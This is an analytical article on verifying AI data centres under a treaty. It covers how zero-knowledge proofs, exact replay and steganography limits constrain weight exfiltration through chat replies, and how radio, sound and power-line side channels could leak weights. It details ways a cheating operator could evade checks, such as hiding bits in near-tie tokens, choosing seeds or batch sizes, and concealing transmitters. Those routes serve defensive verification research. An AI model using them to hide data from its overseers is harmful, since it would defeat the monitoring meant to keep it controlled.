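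The main objection to these proofs is how much computation they take. Cankaya uses the figures for zkLLM, a proof system for language models, which took 803 seconds on one GPU to prove a single pass over 2,048 tokens by a model with 13 billion parameters. At that speed, one GPU can make about 108 proofs a day. The table gives Cankaya's figures for the fleet of 200,000 GPUs. The last column is calculated from those figures, assuming a cheat forges every token of a reply.

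| GPUs making proofs | Proofs per day | Share of replies checked | If every proof passes, a day's forged share is below (95% confidence) | Expected leak before the first failed proof |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 110 | 1 in 160 million | 2.7% | 700 GB |
| 10 | 1,100 | 1 in 16 million | 0.28% | 70 GB |
| 100 | 11,000 | 1 in 1.6 million | 0.028% | 7 GB |
| 1,000 | 108,000 | 1 in 160,000 | 0.0028% | 0.7 GB |

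Cankaya concludes that the proofs may already be useful for setting an upper limit on the share of false records. That holds for the share, but the amount of data leaked could still be large. With one GPU making proofs, a cheater would have about a 24% chance of sending out the whole terabyte undetected. With 200 GPUs, the expected leak would be about 3.4 gigabytes, compared with about 4 megabytes if the same GPUs did ordinary replay.

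Larger models should not increase the expected leak. Cankaya extends a trend from zkLLM to assume that a model a hundred times larger would need only ten times as much work per proof. This looks optimistic, because the prover has to process every weight in the model. But even if the work per proof grew a hundredfold, the fleet would also send about a hundred times fewer replies, so the share of replies checked and the expected leak would stay the same.

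### A dispute about the overhead

Other estimates of the computing needed for proofs are much higher. One experimenter found that proofs for very small models took over a million times as long as running the models, but argued that this could still be tolerable. If a cluster set aside 0.1% of its computing for proofs, it could prove one token in a billion. A cheat could then expect to send about a billion false tokens before failing a proof. Those tokens could carry roughly two gigabytes, far less than the weights of a large model.

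Someone who had consulted specialists in these proofs replied that nobody can prove a token by itself. A language model computes each token from everything before it, so the proof has to cover the whole context. With an average context of 10,000 tokens, each proof takes 10,000 times more computation. The expected leak rises from two gigabytes to about 21 terabytes, so the forbidden model could be copied out twenty times.

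One possible way to reduce the work is to prove only the last step and accept the model's stored intermediate results for the earlier tokens as given. The prover could then forge those results, which would leak more data than forging tokens. The experimenter later estimated that the results take up about 30 kilobytes per token for one large recent model, while the token itself takes up about two bytes. If the taps sit between racks and the intermediate results pass through them, a billion forged steps could leak about 30 terabytes. The experimenter still did not find this too worrying, but a leak that size could include the whole model, so the limit would do little to prevent theft.

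Each zkLLM proof in the table above already covers all 2,048 tokens, so the objection about context does not apply. The disagreement is about the overhead per token. At the speed Cankaya assumes for the fleet, a GPU produces 2,048 tokens in about a second, so a proof that takes 803 seconds has an overhead of roughly 800 times, not a million. The difference probably comes partly from the very small models in the experiment, where the fixed work in each proof makes up more of the overhead. It would be unwise to rely on either number until somebody times these proofs on a model as large as those companies serve.

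A further problem with the lower figure is that the proof covers a slightly different computation from the one the chips performed. Systems such as zkLLM work with whole numbers, so they first convert the model to fixed-point arithmetic, which rounds differently from a GPU. Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang note this difference in *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible* (2026) and consider it acceptable for inference. It may be less acceptable for tracing replies, because rounding can determine which of two nearly tied words comes next.

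Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues propose a design for training that would prove the arithmetic the GPU actually did. The prover commits to intermediate results at every step as the model trains. When the verifier challenges a step, the prover repeats it on ordinary GPUs and proves only a random sample of the numbers. By the same sampling formula, checking 4,605 numbers leaves a chance of about one in 10^20 of missing an error that affects 1% of all the numbers. They estimate that proving only this sample reduces the proof's overhead by a factor of about 100,000. They cite an earlier estimate by Baker and colleagues that zero-knowledge proofs would make training about 500,000 times more expensive, and think the prover's overhead during training could instead be a few per cent.

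This would be a large improvement, but it has not been demonstrated. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues list thirteen open problems and expect a working demonstration to take about three years. The method is also less suited to chat replies than to training. If a cheat changes one number out of a million, a sample of 4,605 has less than a 0.5% chance of including it, and one changed number near the end of the computation can change a word in the reply. A version for inference would probably have to prove the last steps in full.

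### Valid proofs of false statements

A zero-knowledge proof shows only that the prover's numbers satisfy a set of equations, called the circuit. If the programmers left out an equation, the prover can prove false statements even when the mathematics of the proof system is sound.

Division is a simple example, and fixed-point arithmetic uses it constantly for rounding. To show that 17 divided by 5 is 3 with remainder 2, the circuit must check that 5 × 3 + 2 = 17 and that the remainder is smaller than 5. Without the second check, the prover can claim that the answer is 1 with remainder 12, since 5 × 1 + 12 is also 17. Proofs of correct answers still pass, so ordinary testing may never reveal that the check is missing.

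Programmers have made this kind of error in real proof systems. A circuit for a large language model would contain a great many operations, and a programmer could leave something out of any of them. More challenges will not stop a prover that has found such a gap, because every false record will pass. By contrast, a cheat would need a flaw that works on all three of Cankaya's machines.

The best protection against a gap in the circuit is probably to keep the old records. If somebody discovers the gap two years later, the verifier can demand new proofs of the same replies with a corrected circuit, and the prover cannot change what it committed to. This would not undo a leak, but a prover that has to avoid detection would need to be confident that nobody will find the gap while the records last.

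## How much can be hidden inside outputs that pass the check?

A recorded reply can pass a replay and still carry a hidden message if the verifier would have accepted more than one version of it. Hiding messages in innocent-looking content is called steganography, and chat replies leave a lot of room for it because a language model chooses many of its words partly at random.

### How a model picks a word

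At every step, the model gives each token in its vocabulary a score, known as a logit. The software that runs the model turns the scores into probabilities:

p_i = exp(z_i / T) / Σ_j exp(z_j / T)

Here z_i is the score of token i, and T is the temperature. A higher temperature spreads the probability more evenly across tokens. The software usually drops the least likely tokens and then picks one of the rest at random.

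Suppose a reply begins "The cat", and the next word has a 50% chance of being "sat", a 30% chance of being "slept" and a 20% chance of being "ran". All three would look natural to a reader. A prover that chooses the word itself, instead of leaving it to chance, can send about 1.5 bits with its choice. (This is the entropy of the draw, the average number of bits it takes to record which word came up.)

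A filter that flags surprising text would catch weights encoded as gibberish, but not weights hidden in a reply made up of likely words. Better filters would not solve this. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues, 2025) cites a 2002 proof by Hopper, Langford and von Ahn that, if basic cryptography works at all, a sender can hide nearly as many bits as the randomness of the text allows, and any efficient test will flag the result hardly more often than it flags honest text. The method in the proof may be too slow to use, but a verifier who sees only the text cannot assume that it is.

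### Sharing the seed

The verifier can do much better if it also knows the random numbers. Computers usually produce these from a short starting number called a seed, and the same seed always gives the same sequence.

A common way to draw a word is to divide the line from 0 to 1 into segments whose lengths equal the words' probabilities. In the example, "sat" gets 0 to 0.5, "slept" gets 0.5 to 0.8, and "ran" gets 0.8 to 1. If the next random number is 0.62, the word is "slept". A verifier who has the seed also gets 0.62 and expects "slept", so a recorded "sat" is wrong, however natural it looks. The prover can no longer choose among the words, so the amount it can hide in this one falls from 1.5 bits to zero.

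The popular open-source program vLLM uses another method, which adds a random number to each token's score and picks the token with the highest total. With this method too, the seed and the scores together determine the token.

The verifier can read the question and the recorded reply in a single pass and work out, for each position, which word should have followed the recorded text before it. If it instead regenerated the reply word by word, a single difference from the record would make everything after that point differ too. Rinberg and colleagues put the throughput of the single-pass method at 3 to 10 times that of ordinary generation. Replaying one reply in 1,000 for a fleet of 200,000 GPUs would then take between 20 and 70 GPUs, instead of 200.

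### Why an honest replay can differ

Computers round the result of every addition, so the order in which they add numbers can change the total. For example, a machine that keeps three significant digits might add 100, 0.4 and 0.4. If it adds from left to right, it rounds 100.4 to 100, and adding the second 0.4 gives 100 again. If it adds the small numbers first, it gets 0.8, and 100.8 rounds to 101.

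A GPU adds up thousands of numbers at a time, in an order that depends on the type of chip, the software and how many requests the chip is processing together. A different order rounds differently, so the results can vary slightly between runs. These differences usually don't matter. But if the random number used to pick the next word is 0.50003, and the boundary between "sat" and "slept" falls at 0.50001 in one run and 0.50004 in another, the two runs produce different words.

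These near-ties are rare. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) found that more than 98% of tokens matched exactly when both sides used the same seed. Where they didn't match, there were usually only two or three candidates. The rate of mismatches depends on how the provider runs the model. Rinberg and colleagues requested 1,000 replies to one prompt from OpenAI's 4o-mini, all with the same seed, and the replies split at about 5% of the positions they passed through. For Llama 3.1 8B on their own machine, the figure was 0.2%.

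An honest prover cannot control which way a near-tie falls, so the verifier has to accept either word. A dishonest prover can choose.

### A ceiling on what passes

Rinberg and colleagues model this as a game. Their attacker is a thief who has taken over a company's servers, but the mathematics also applies to a prover who owns them. The attacker receives a random string of n bits, which represents the model's weights, and must write a reply from which an accomplice can recover the string. The attacker and accomplice may agree on any code beforehand. A warden who knows the seed sees the reply first and can block it.

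The attacker wins if the reply gets past the warden and the accomplice recovers every bit of the n-bit string. The warden's policy is secure if it rarely stops honest replies and keeps the attacker's chance of winning at most slightly above 2^−n, the chance of guessing the string.

If the warden would accept A_t different tokens at position t, that position can leak at most log₂ A_t bits. The most a whole reply can leak is the sum of these limits over all positions. This bound holds for any code the attacker uses, so the verifier doesn't have to guess how the message is hidden.

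The verifier's machine estimates how likely each token would have been, given the seed and a little numerical noise, and accepts those above a threshold. This estimate gave about 0.1% of honest tokens from one model the worst possible score, so Rinberg and colleagues add a second test based on the model's original ranking of the tokens. In their main results, a token that fails the first test but ranks in the top eight is classed as suspicious and can carry at most 3 bits. A token that fails both tests is classed as dangerous, and they assume it carries the full 17 bits.

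The tests used four open models with between 3 and 30 billion parameters, 500 prompts from a collection of real chats, and replies of up to 500 tokens. With the largest model, Qwen3-30B-A3B, an attacker could send hidden data at less than 0.5% of the theoretical maximum rate, or a little under 0.1 bits per token.

The paper, revised in March 2026, gives two different false-alarm rates. The abstract puts the rate below 10⁻², or 1%, while the list of contributions gives 10⁻² per cent, or 0.01%. The lower figure is almost certainly the intended one. Flagging 1% of tokens, at 17 bits each, would by itself put the leak at 1% of the maximum.

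Even if only 0.01% of honest tokens were flagged, nearly a fifth of honest 2,000-token replies would contain at least one flagged token. A single flag therefore cannot justify an accusation, and the verifier has to add up flags over many replies. Rinberg and colleagues leave the method for doing this to the defender.

They also prove tighter limits for an accomplice who does not know the seed. If two tokens pass at 2% of positions and only one passes elsewhere, the limit is about 0.02 bits per token, provided the attacker has no time to search through many possible replies. Another formula, meant to be even tighter, gives 0.86 bits for the same values, so it appears to contain a slip.

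All these figures depend on how often near-ties occur. Questions of up to 12,000 tokens made the measured results only slightly worse, but nobody has measured what happens when an attacker searches for prompts that maximize near-ties, which Rinberg and colleagues name as an open question. This matters a great deal here because people outside the cluster can send any prompts they like.

### Noise or tampering

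Karvonen and colleagues use the same idea to check whether a company is running the model it advertises. Their Token-DiFR (the letters stand for "divergence from reference") measures how far each recorded token is from the one the verifier expected:

δ = (z_v + T·g_v) − (z_c + T·g_c)

Here v is the verifier's token, c is the recorded token, and g is the random number the seed assigns to each token. If v and c are the same, δ is zero. If the verifier's token totals 5.31, rounding could easily explain a recorded token that totals 5.30, but not one that totals 2.10.

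A single token is weak evidence, so the verifier averages the score over many. Token-DiFR needed at most 300 tokens to detect that a provider had compressed a model's weights to four bits each, with an AUC above 0.999 (1 means perfect separation). Subtler changes took between 1,000 and 5,000 tokens to detect, because they often left more than 95% of the tokens unchanged.

Karvonen and colleagues simulated a bug that made the software ignore the scores 1% of the time and pick one of the two most likely tokens at random. This was one of the hardest tests. It is also the most relevant to hidden messages, because a prover who made those picks on purpose could send about 0.01 bits per token.

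The average score could not separate this bug from ordinary noise when the honest runs of Qwen3-30B-A3B came from a mixture of A100 and H200 GPUs. It could when the verifier used the same hardware and software as the prover. Giving more weight to rare, large deviations also helped, so a verifier should probably do both.

Someone also has to decide how much noise to accept from an honest prover. One widely used program differed from vLLM about as much as a mild form of compression did, and Karvonen and colleagues excluded that program from the honest runs. They leave such decisions to the user. Under a treaty, the two sides would have to negotiate them, and a prover that wants to cheat would argue for a wide tolerance.

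Karvonen and colleagues also propose Activation-DiFR, which compares compressed samples of the model's internal values. It detects four-bit compression from only two tokens and needs 25–75% less data than earlier methods of this type. But it does little against hidden messages, because it does not check how the prover chose the words. A prover could write any text, run the approved model over it and submit the genuine internal values.

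Neither group tested speculative decoding, a common technique in which a small model drafts several tokens and the large model checks them all at once. It often makes generation 1.5 to 2.5 times faster. Some versions accept any drafted token that is likely enough, which could give the prover more choice over which tokens to output. An agreement would have to restrict the technique or require the prover to record the drafts as well.

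### Forty megabits per second

A tenth of a bit per token sounds harmless, but a large cluster produces a lot of tokens. Cankaya and colleagues do the calculation for 200,000 GPUs that each generate 2,000 tokens a second:

0.1 bits × 2,000 × 200,000 = 40 million bits per second

At that rate, the terabyte of forbidden weights would be out of the cluster in 2.3 days. Rinberg and colleagues estimate more than 200 days for a model of the same size because they assume a much smaller service. Without any checks, its replies could carry about 1 terabyte a day, compared with 73 terabytes for the larger fleet.

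The table shows how the time depends on the number of bits the prover can choose freely.

| Free bits per token | Leak from the whole fleet | Time to send a terabyte |
|---|---|---|
| 17 (no check) | 6.8 gigabits per second | 20 minutes |
| 0.1 | 40 megabits per second | 2.3 days |
| 0.02 | 8 megabits per second | 12 days |
| 0.00003 | 12 kilobits per second | 21 years |

To limit the leak to a terabyte over twenty years, the verifier could allow only about one free bit per 30,000 tokens. Replaying more of the traffic does not reduce the leak, because these replies all pass the check.

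Cankaya and colleagues stress that 40 megabits per second is a worst case. It assumes that the fleet runs at full capacity day and night and that the attacker controls every reply. The underlying limit also assumes that the receiver knows the seeds and has a copy of the approved model to work out which words were near-ties.

These conditions are demanding for a thief. If accomplices received only 1% of the replies, leaking the terabyte would take about 230 days. But a prover under a treaty would easily meet most of the conditions. It owns the approved model and would normally know the seeds. It also runs the machine that encrypts the replies after they leave the gateway, so it can read all of them without accomplices among the users. Only the constant full load is clearly unrealistic, and at half load leaking the terabyte would still take less than five days.

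### Reproducing every bit

The leak would disappear if an honest replay always gave exactly the same result. In *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs*, Cankaya argues that this is usually possible. Most inference software picks a routine according to the shape of the data, which depends partly on the batch size, and each routine adds numbers in a fixed order. A verifier who recreates the original conditions should therefore get the same rounding errors.

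Cankaya tested this on rented NVIDIA GPUs, using ordinary software without any special settings. Repeated runs usually agreed to the last bit, even on different cards of the same type. Changing the number of other requests in the batch often changed the result, but changing their content never did. Besides the seed and the sampling settings, the prover would have to record:

- the type of chip
- the exact weights, in the number format the chips used
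- how it divided the model among the chips
- the version of every piece of software, including any custom routines
- the batch size at each step.

If the chips process new questions and unfinished replies together, the prover must also record the length of each. Only the batch details change often while a service is running, so the extra record is small.

Exact replay fails when a routine uses atomic operations. These let different parts of the chip add to a shared total as soon as they finish, so the order of the additions can change between runs. In Cankaya's tests, this affected only some models that store their weights as low-precision integers. Switching to another routine fixed the problem for one of them, so an agreement could probably just forbid atomic operations in inference.

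Different hardware is a bigger obstacle. The H100 and H200 gave identical results, but the A100 did not match them. A verifier who lacks the right chips, or doesn't trust them, could imitate their rounding in software. Cankaya built an emulator that does this entirely on ordinary processors. Its output matched that of four types of NVIDIA GPU bit for bit for one of the two main parts of a model's layers, and it matched the A100's output for a complete 4-billion-parameter model in tests of up to 250 tokens.

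On an H100 with a 100-token input, NVIDIA's software used a proprietary routine, and 37.9% of the values in one step differed from the emulator's. The emulator also does not yet cover chips from other makers or mixture-of-experts models, which use only part of their weights for each token. Cankaya expects it to extend to both. Covering mixture-of-experts models seems more urgent, since most leading models are of this kind.

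Emulation is also slow. Cankaya's estimates imply that 3,200 checks a day would take at least 30 large server processors. Replaying one reply in 1,000 for the whole fleet would take about 160,000 processors. The emulator would therefore be more useful for occasionally checking the verifier's own replay machines than for replaying the traffic.

A prover could instead use routines that give the same result for any batch size. Thinking Machines, an American AI company, has written some, which reduce throughput by about 20% according to Cankaya. The Chinese company DeepSeek reports minimal overhead for its V4 model, and negligible overhead during token generation. These are DeepSeek's own claims, but V4 is a large mixture-of-experts model in commercial use, so they suggest that exact replay need not slow a model much.

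Researchers have also suggested two ways to tolerate the noise. Rinberg and colleagues propose that the server settle near-ties by a fixed rule, such as alphabetical order. This should make disagreements rarer, though the two sides could still disagree about what counts as a near-tie. Cankaya and colleagues suggest that the cluster send the scores of about 50 likely tokens to a warden, which adds a little noise of its own and picks the token. They estimate that the round trip would take microseconds, while generating a token takes about 30 milliseconds. No tests of either suggestion have been published, and exact replay looks closer to practical use.

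### What the prover can still choose

Under exact replay, only one reply passes for a given question, seed and set of conditions. But a prover that can choose the seed or the conditions can still choose among replies.

Choosing between two seeds for a reply can hide one bit in it, and choosing among a thousand can hide about ten. At 17 billion replies a day, one bit per reply would send out the terabyte in about 470 days. Rinberg and colleagues therefore require a trusted source of random numbers, seeds that each belong to one request, and a strict limit on restarts. Under a treaty, the two sides could generate the seeds by coin flip, as they would for the packet headers.

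The batch size is harder to deal with. Recording it lets the verifier reproduce the reply, but the prover still chose the size. Batch size changes a token only at near-ties, which are perhaps 2% of tokens, so the prover could use this choice to send up to about 0.02 bits per token, or 8 megabits per second across the fleet. The real figure is probably lower, because all the requests in a batch share one size. The fixed batching rule that keeps messages out of the log would also close this channel, as would routines like DeepSeek's.

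Cankaya points out that if these routines keep the batch size from affecting the output, the verifier can no longer use the output to check the batch size. A prover could then add unreported work to a batch without leaving any trace in the replies. The parties to an agreement may have to decide whether stopping results from leaking matters more than detecting hidden work.

The gateway records users' questions, but chat services often add their own instructions. If those instructions contain a secret, an approved model will repeat it. The verifier should therefore require the prover to fix such text in advance or trace it to a recorded input.

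The labels attached to each reply need similar rules. Suppose the service gives every reply a random 128-bit identification number. If the prover may choose these numbers, it can use them to send 25 megabits of hidden data per second, even if the verifier can reproduce every word of the replies. A simple rule would be to compute each number from the hash of the question.

Exact replay may matter even more for newly trained models. Training uses atomic operations more often than inference does, although Cankaya says leading developers already prefer alternatives that give repeatable results. If replaying an approved training run left the last bit of each weight uncertain, a file with a trillion weights could hide 125 gigabytes of data. An agreement should probably let new weights leave the cluster only if the verifier can reproduce them exactly.

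## How much can leave by radio, sound, power lines and other physical paths?

Every check so far assumes that results leave through a cable the verifier is watching. The Secure Gateway Device of Cankaya and colleagues is meant to stop only leaks "through the tapped wires". If the operator sends the forbidden weights out another way, the verifier can hash every packet and replay every reply without finding anything wrong.

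Security researchers call these other routes physical side channels. On 29 May 2026, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American nonprofit that works on the dangers of advanced AI, published a survey of them titled *Suppressing Side Channels in an Untrusted Data Center via Retrofitted Defenses*. It covers how much information each route could carry and how a verifier could limit that amount. Cankaya wrote the survey and relies on it in the wider design.

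A computer can leak data by radio without a purpose-built transmitter. Its memory chips give off faint radio waves as they work, and software can change the pattern of those waves. In the fastest such experiment in the survey, an ordinary desktop PC sent 300 kilobits per second, which is 3,000 times the 100 bits per second that might still get through the cleaned cables of a 100,000-GPU cluster. At 300 kilobits per second, the PC could send the terabyte of forbidden weights in ten months.

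### The limit on any signal

The Shannon–Hartley theorem sets a maximum rate for any signal in the presence of noise:

C = B log₂(1 + SNR)

C is the maximum rate in bits per second. B is the bandwidth, the width in hertz of the frequency range the signal occupies. SNR is the signal-to-noise ratio, the signal's power at the receiver divided by the noise power there. A signal that occupies 1,000 hertz and has three times the power of the noise can carry at most 1,000 × log₂(4), or 2,000, bits per second.

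This limit holds for any code, like the ceiling on hidden messages in replies. Radio offers a very wide range of frequencies, and the operator chooses which to use, so the verifier has to lower the SNR rather than limit the bandwidth. It can weaken the signal with walls and filters, or add noise. It can also listen for signals, which forces an operator who wants to stay hidden to transmit at lower power.

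Engineers measure ratios of power in decibels (dB), and every 10 dB is a factor of ten. The survey works out two cases for a band one gigahertz wide:

- To hold the rate to 1% of the bandwidth, log₂(1 + SNR) must be 0.01, so the SNR must be about 0.007. The signal has to be about 22 dB below the noise.
- To hold the rate to one kilobit per second, log₂(1 + SNR) must be 0.000001, so the SNR must be about 0.0000007. The signal has to be about 62 dB below the noise, or 1.4 million times weaker.

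The first limit is much too loose, because 1% of a gigahertz still allows 10 megabits per second, which is enough to send out the terabyte in nine days.

MIRI cites tests in which existing enclosures, built to a US National Security Agency specification, weakened radio signals between 100 megahertz and 10 gigahertz by 100 dB. This is more than the 62 dB in the second requirement, but the two figures can't be compared directly. The 62 dB is the gap between signal and noise at the receiver, while the 100 dB is how much the enclosure weakens the signal, and a strong signal will still be fairly strong afterwards.

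Suppose the operator hides a one-milliwatt transmitter in a server. Natural noise at room temperature has a power of about four trillionths of a watt over one gigahertz, so the signal starts 84 dB above the noise. The enclosure weakens it by 100 dB, to 16 dB below the noise, where the theoretical limit is about 36 megabits per second. A real receiver would get far less, because this limit assumes that it catches all the escaping power and adds no noise of its own. But the enclosure alone does not guarantee that leakage stays within the target. That would take another 46 dB, either from added noise or from sensors good enough that the operator would have to cut the transmitter's power to 25 billionths of a watt to avoid detection.

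Enclosures for AI racks would also perform worse than the tested ones, because they need openings for cooling air, thick power cables and many optical fibres. By the survey's figures, a millimetre of steel weakens an 800-megahertz signal by more than 1,200 dB, so practically all leakage is through the gaps.

### What each path can carry

The table gives rates that MIRI collected from published experiments, or estimated itself where it found none. The last column is calculated from those rates. A Faraday cage is a metal enclosure that blocks radio waves.

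| Path | Rate | Conditions | Time to send a terabyte |
|---|---|---|---|
| Radio | 300 kilobits per second | Ordinary desktop PC, aerial close by | 10 months |
| Radio | 100 kilobits per second | The same, through 15 cm of concrete | 2.5 years |
| Vibrations picked up by optical fibre | Megabits per second (estimate) | Purpose-built equipment | Weeks to months |
| Sound in air | 800 kilobits per second | Purpose-built devices 0.7 m apart | 4 months |
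| Sound in air | 180 kilobits per second | Purpose-built devices 6 m apart | 17 months |
| Sound in metal | 17 megabits per second | Through 6 cm of steel | 5 days |
| Sound in water | 4 megabits per second | Through layers of steel, water and steel | 3 weeks |
| Power lines | 1 kilobit per second | Ordinary desktop PC, software only | 250 years |
| Power lines | Several megabits per second | Hidden modems | Weeks |
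| Electrical signals in cooling water | Hundreds of kilobits per second (estimate) | 2 m of water | Months to years |
| Magnetic fields | 40 bits per second | Ordinary computer in a Faraday cage, receiver 1.5 m away | 6,000 years |

Data could also leave by two simpler routes. An undeclared optical fibre with its own laser works like any other network cable and could carry far more than anything in the table. It is less than a millimetre thick, so the operator could hide it inside almost any solid object. A technician who carries out a single 1-terabyte drive each year moves as much data as a channel running continuously at 250 kilobits per second.

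The power-line figure of one kilobit per second comes from *PowerHammer* (Guri et al., 2018), which measured it on a desktop PC with a sensor clamped around the PC's own power cable. A server reached only 200 bits per second with under 1% errors, and at 500 bits per second about a quarter of the bits were wrong. The signal also faded quickly with distance from the machine. At the building's electrical panel, where it mixed with noise from everything else on the circuit, even the PC sent only about 10 bits per second.

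The server in *PowerHammer* had three times as many processor cores as the PC, yet its signal was weaker. An AI rack draws far more power than that server, but it won't necessarily produce a stronger signal.

The radio experiment also took place in favourable conditions. The experimenters used office PCs that were doing little else, and for the fastest result they put the aerial where the signal was strongest. They could pick up a usable signal from about three metres away when the PC had a metal case, and from more than eight when the case had a glass panel. Yu, Fu and colleagues, who study the same kind of radiation, say that relying on ideal radio surroundings and a fixed layout makes such attacks less convincing. In a data centre, the metal racks would block the signal and thousands of busy machines would drown it out.

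The results for sound in metal come from devices pressed onto clean, flat surfaces with gel, and racks in use have few such surfaces. The figure for water is for a signal crossing a thin layer, not travelling along a pipe. The estimate for electrical signals in water is a rough calculation. The survey gives 1.5 megabits per second, but the stated inputs give about 1.1, and somebody has to block this path at either rate.

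However, most of these experimenters lacked a prover's advantages. The software-only attacks assume an attacker who has infected somebody else's computer and must smuggle a receiver into the building. A prover owns the building, so it can choose the servers, build receivers into the walls and practise for years on a copy. The published rates are therefore not an upper limit or a good prediction of what a prover could achieve, so the survey relies on the Shannon–Hartley limit instead.

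Low-frequency magnetic fields pass through metal that blocks radio. *BeatCoin* (2018), a study of stealing cryptocurrency keys, warns that such signals can escape a Faraday cage. MIRI proposes no defence against magnetic or heat signals because both carry data too slowly to leak much. This is reasonable for model weights but not for small secrets, since a 256-bit key would leak in less than seven seconds at 40 bits per second.

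### Walls, noise and sensors

MIRI sketches a defence that a verifier could add to an existing data centre. It puts an enclosure around each group of eight NVIDIA racks, which together hold 576 accelerators.

The enclosure is a sheet-metal box with at least five sides, meant to block radio signals. Air, water and cables enter through ducts with at least two right-angled bends, which make it harder for a signal to get through. More metal sheets separate the racks. A jammer inside the box aims random radio noise at the machines. The noise is far stronger than their normal emissions but too weak to harm them. An aerial behind the jammer monitors for unexpected signals.

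The jammer's noise would normally drown out any signal at that aerial too. One solution is to switch the jammer off for short, unpredictable moments and listen. The operator's transmitter cannot react in time, because its signal is already on the way. The other is to leave the jammer on and subtract its noise, which the verifier generated and the operator cannot predict. An experiment with ordinary radios removed 39 dB of noise this way.

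If a transmitter has to stay below the remaining noise, its signal must be at least 39 dB below the full jamming. At that limit, it could still send about 180 kilobits per second over one gigahertz of bandwidth. A sensor could detect weaker signals by listening for a long time. Otherwise, some other measure must supply the missing 23 dB.

The enclosure can lower the ratio of signal to jamming only for receivers in some places. The survey's formula divides the weakened signal by the jammer's full power, which is correct if the receiver is inside another enclosure with its own jammer. But if the receiver is in the corridor, the wall weakens the jamming as much as the signal, so the ratio stays the same. The wall then helps only once both are weaker than the natural noise outside. The verifier would need to add noise in the corridor as well, or make sure that nobody can put a receiver there.

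The type of noise also matters. In the radio experiment, the receiver could recognise the signal's pattern, so ordinary interference barely affected it. The experimenters recommend jamming with noise that has a similar pattern.

Power cables are harder to protect because they have to carry a large current. A filter can block high frequencies, but it has to let through the 50 or 60 hertz of the mains, and commercial filters typically let through frequencies up to several kilohertz. MIRI calculates that a band of 10 kilohertz could carry between 10 and 67 kilobits per second on each cable, depending on the noise. A group of eight racks with 64 cables could therefore leak up to 4.3 megabits per second despite the filters. The proposed remedy is to add known noise to each cable and monitor for signals hidden beneath it, which should reduce the leak to tens of bits per second per cable. At 30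 bits per second each, the 64 cables would leak about two kilobits per second.

The remaining paths need mostly plumbing and carpentry:

- For sound, air gaps between the racks and soft mounts underneath stop vibrations from passing through solids. Metal sheets reflect nearly all sound that arrives through the air.
- The cooling water falls through air into a transparent tank inside the enclosure. The gap interrupts sound, an electrical connection to the enclosure drains off voltage signals, and inspectors can see any cable hidden in the pipe.
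- Light in the declared fibres becomes electrical data and then light again at the boundary, as in the gateway. A chat service needs only a handful of converters per group, but training could need hundreds, at a few per cent of the cost of the servers.
- A plate of tempered glass under each rack shatters if anybody tunnels under the building and drills up into the machines.

All this equipment sits in a building that belongs to the prover, so it can prevent leaks only if the building is well guarded. MIRI assumes cameras, no unwatched access, surprise inspections and teams from several organisations who watch each other. Without these measures, the prover could cut a hole in the enclosure or carry out a drive.

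### Hardware hidden at the factory

Guards at the data centre cannot prevent the operator from hiding a transmitter in a server before it arrives. Inspectors can switch on a jammer inside an enclosure and measure what leaks out, which is quick enough to do for most of the building. They can also open servers to look for undeclared parts, or compare X-rays of components with a sample known to be genuine, as electronics buyers do to find counterfeits. The most thorough method is to take a rack away and destroy it piece by piece.

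Destroying racks is expensive, and a small sample will probably miss a rare device. MIRI assumes $4 million per rack, so a sample of ten costs $40 million. If one rack in a hundred has hidden hardware, ten teardowns have a 10% chance of finding any, by the same sampling formula used for replies. A fleet of 200,000 GPUs has about 2,800 such racks, and if only one contains a transmitter, the chance falls to 0.4%. Inspectors can improve the odds by sampling only the parts that would make the best hiding places, some of which are much cheaper than a rack.

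They may also fail to recognise the device when they examine it directly. Cankaya describes a demonstration in which researchers sabotaged a chip by changing only its doping, the traces of other elements that control how silicon conducts. The change added no parts, did not alter the layout, and would be nearly impossible to find even with an electron microscope. A review that Cankaya quotes found "no accepted method for proving the absence of vulnerabilities in an electronic system".

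This is the most serious objection to the inspections. The survey leaves open whether the inspector or the attacker has the advantage, and offers only an intuition that intelligence agencies would know where to look. The sensors are probably the better defence, because a chip that inspectors cannot tell from a genuine one still has to emit energy to leak anything, and the sensors monitor for such emissions continuously.

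The prover can buy sensors similar to the verifier's and practise staying below their threshold. MIRI suggests telling the prover only the sensors' minimum sensitivity, so that it can't be sure a signal that escaped detection in rehearsal would also escape the real sensors. But a prover has good reason to refuse sensors of unknown capability in a building that holds its secrets. Cankaya would let both sides check that the sensors work as specified, and would let the sensors send the verifier only an alarm. More thorough checks by the prover would make it harder to keep the sensors' sensitivity secret.

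False alarms could also weaken the deterrent. A critic of Cankaya's wider design, discussing its software for spotting forbidden uses of AI, argued that a cheat could stay within the usual range of false alarms until the verifier got used to ignoring them. The same could happen with radio sensors in a building where thousands of machines emit their own signals.

### A few kilobits per second

With all the layers in place, MIRI expects to limit the leak to single-digit kilobits per second. At five kilobits per second, sending a model with 70 billion parameters of 8 bits each would take about three and a half years, and sending the terabyte of forbidden weights would take about 50 years. These rates are also too low for ordinary training spread over several groups of racks, though slower training methods may need less bandwidth.

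The survey applies this limit to racks or groups of racks, and a large data centre has many of them. A fleet of 200,000 GPUs would fill about 350 groups. If each group leaked five kilobits per second, the total would be about 1.7 megabits per second, and the terabyte could leak in under eight weeks. Protecting it for twenty years would mean keeping the total within 13 kilobits per second, which is less than 40 bits per second for each group.

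The real total should be lower, because the signals also have to get out of the building. MIRI treats the outer wall as a separate perimeter, and *PowerHammer*'s measurements at the electrical panel suggest how much a signal can fade on the way. But an operator could put a receiver inside the building to collect the data from all the groups, so an agreement should set the limit for the whole site.

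MIRI estimates that the equipment would cost $35,000 to $150,000 for each group of eight racks, or about 0.1% to 0.5% of the price of the racks. The sheet metal costs less than $500, and power filters probably account for most of the rest. The price of the filters is uncertain because manufacturers now make them mostly to order and by hand. The estimate leaves out guards, inspections and destroyed racks. Destroying one sample of ten racks would cost $40 million, which is close to the upper estimate for equipping the entire fleet of 200,000 GPUs.

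The proposal comes from three weeks of desk research, and its price list is marked as unfinished. MIRI expects states to want a prototype, and a team trying to defeat it, before they trust the design. Cankaya lists as unsolved or untested the filters suitable for mass production, the enclosures that show tampering, and the jamming method itself, but thinks engineers could test the jamming with little more than household electronics. Published research on side channels is probably only a small part of what intelligence agencies know about them.

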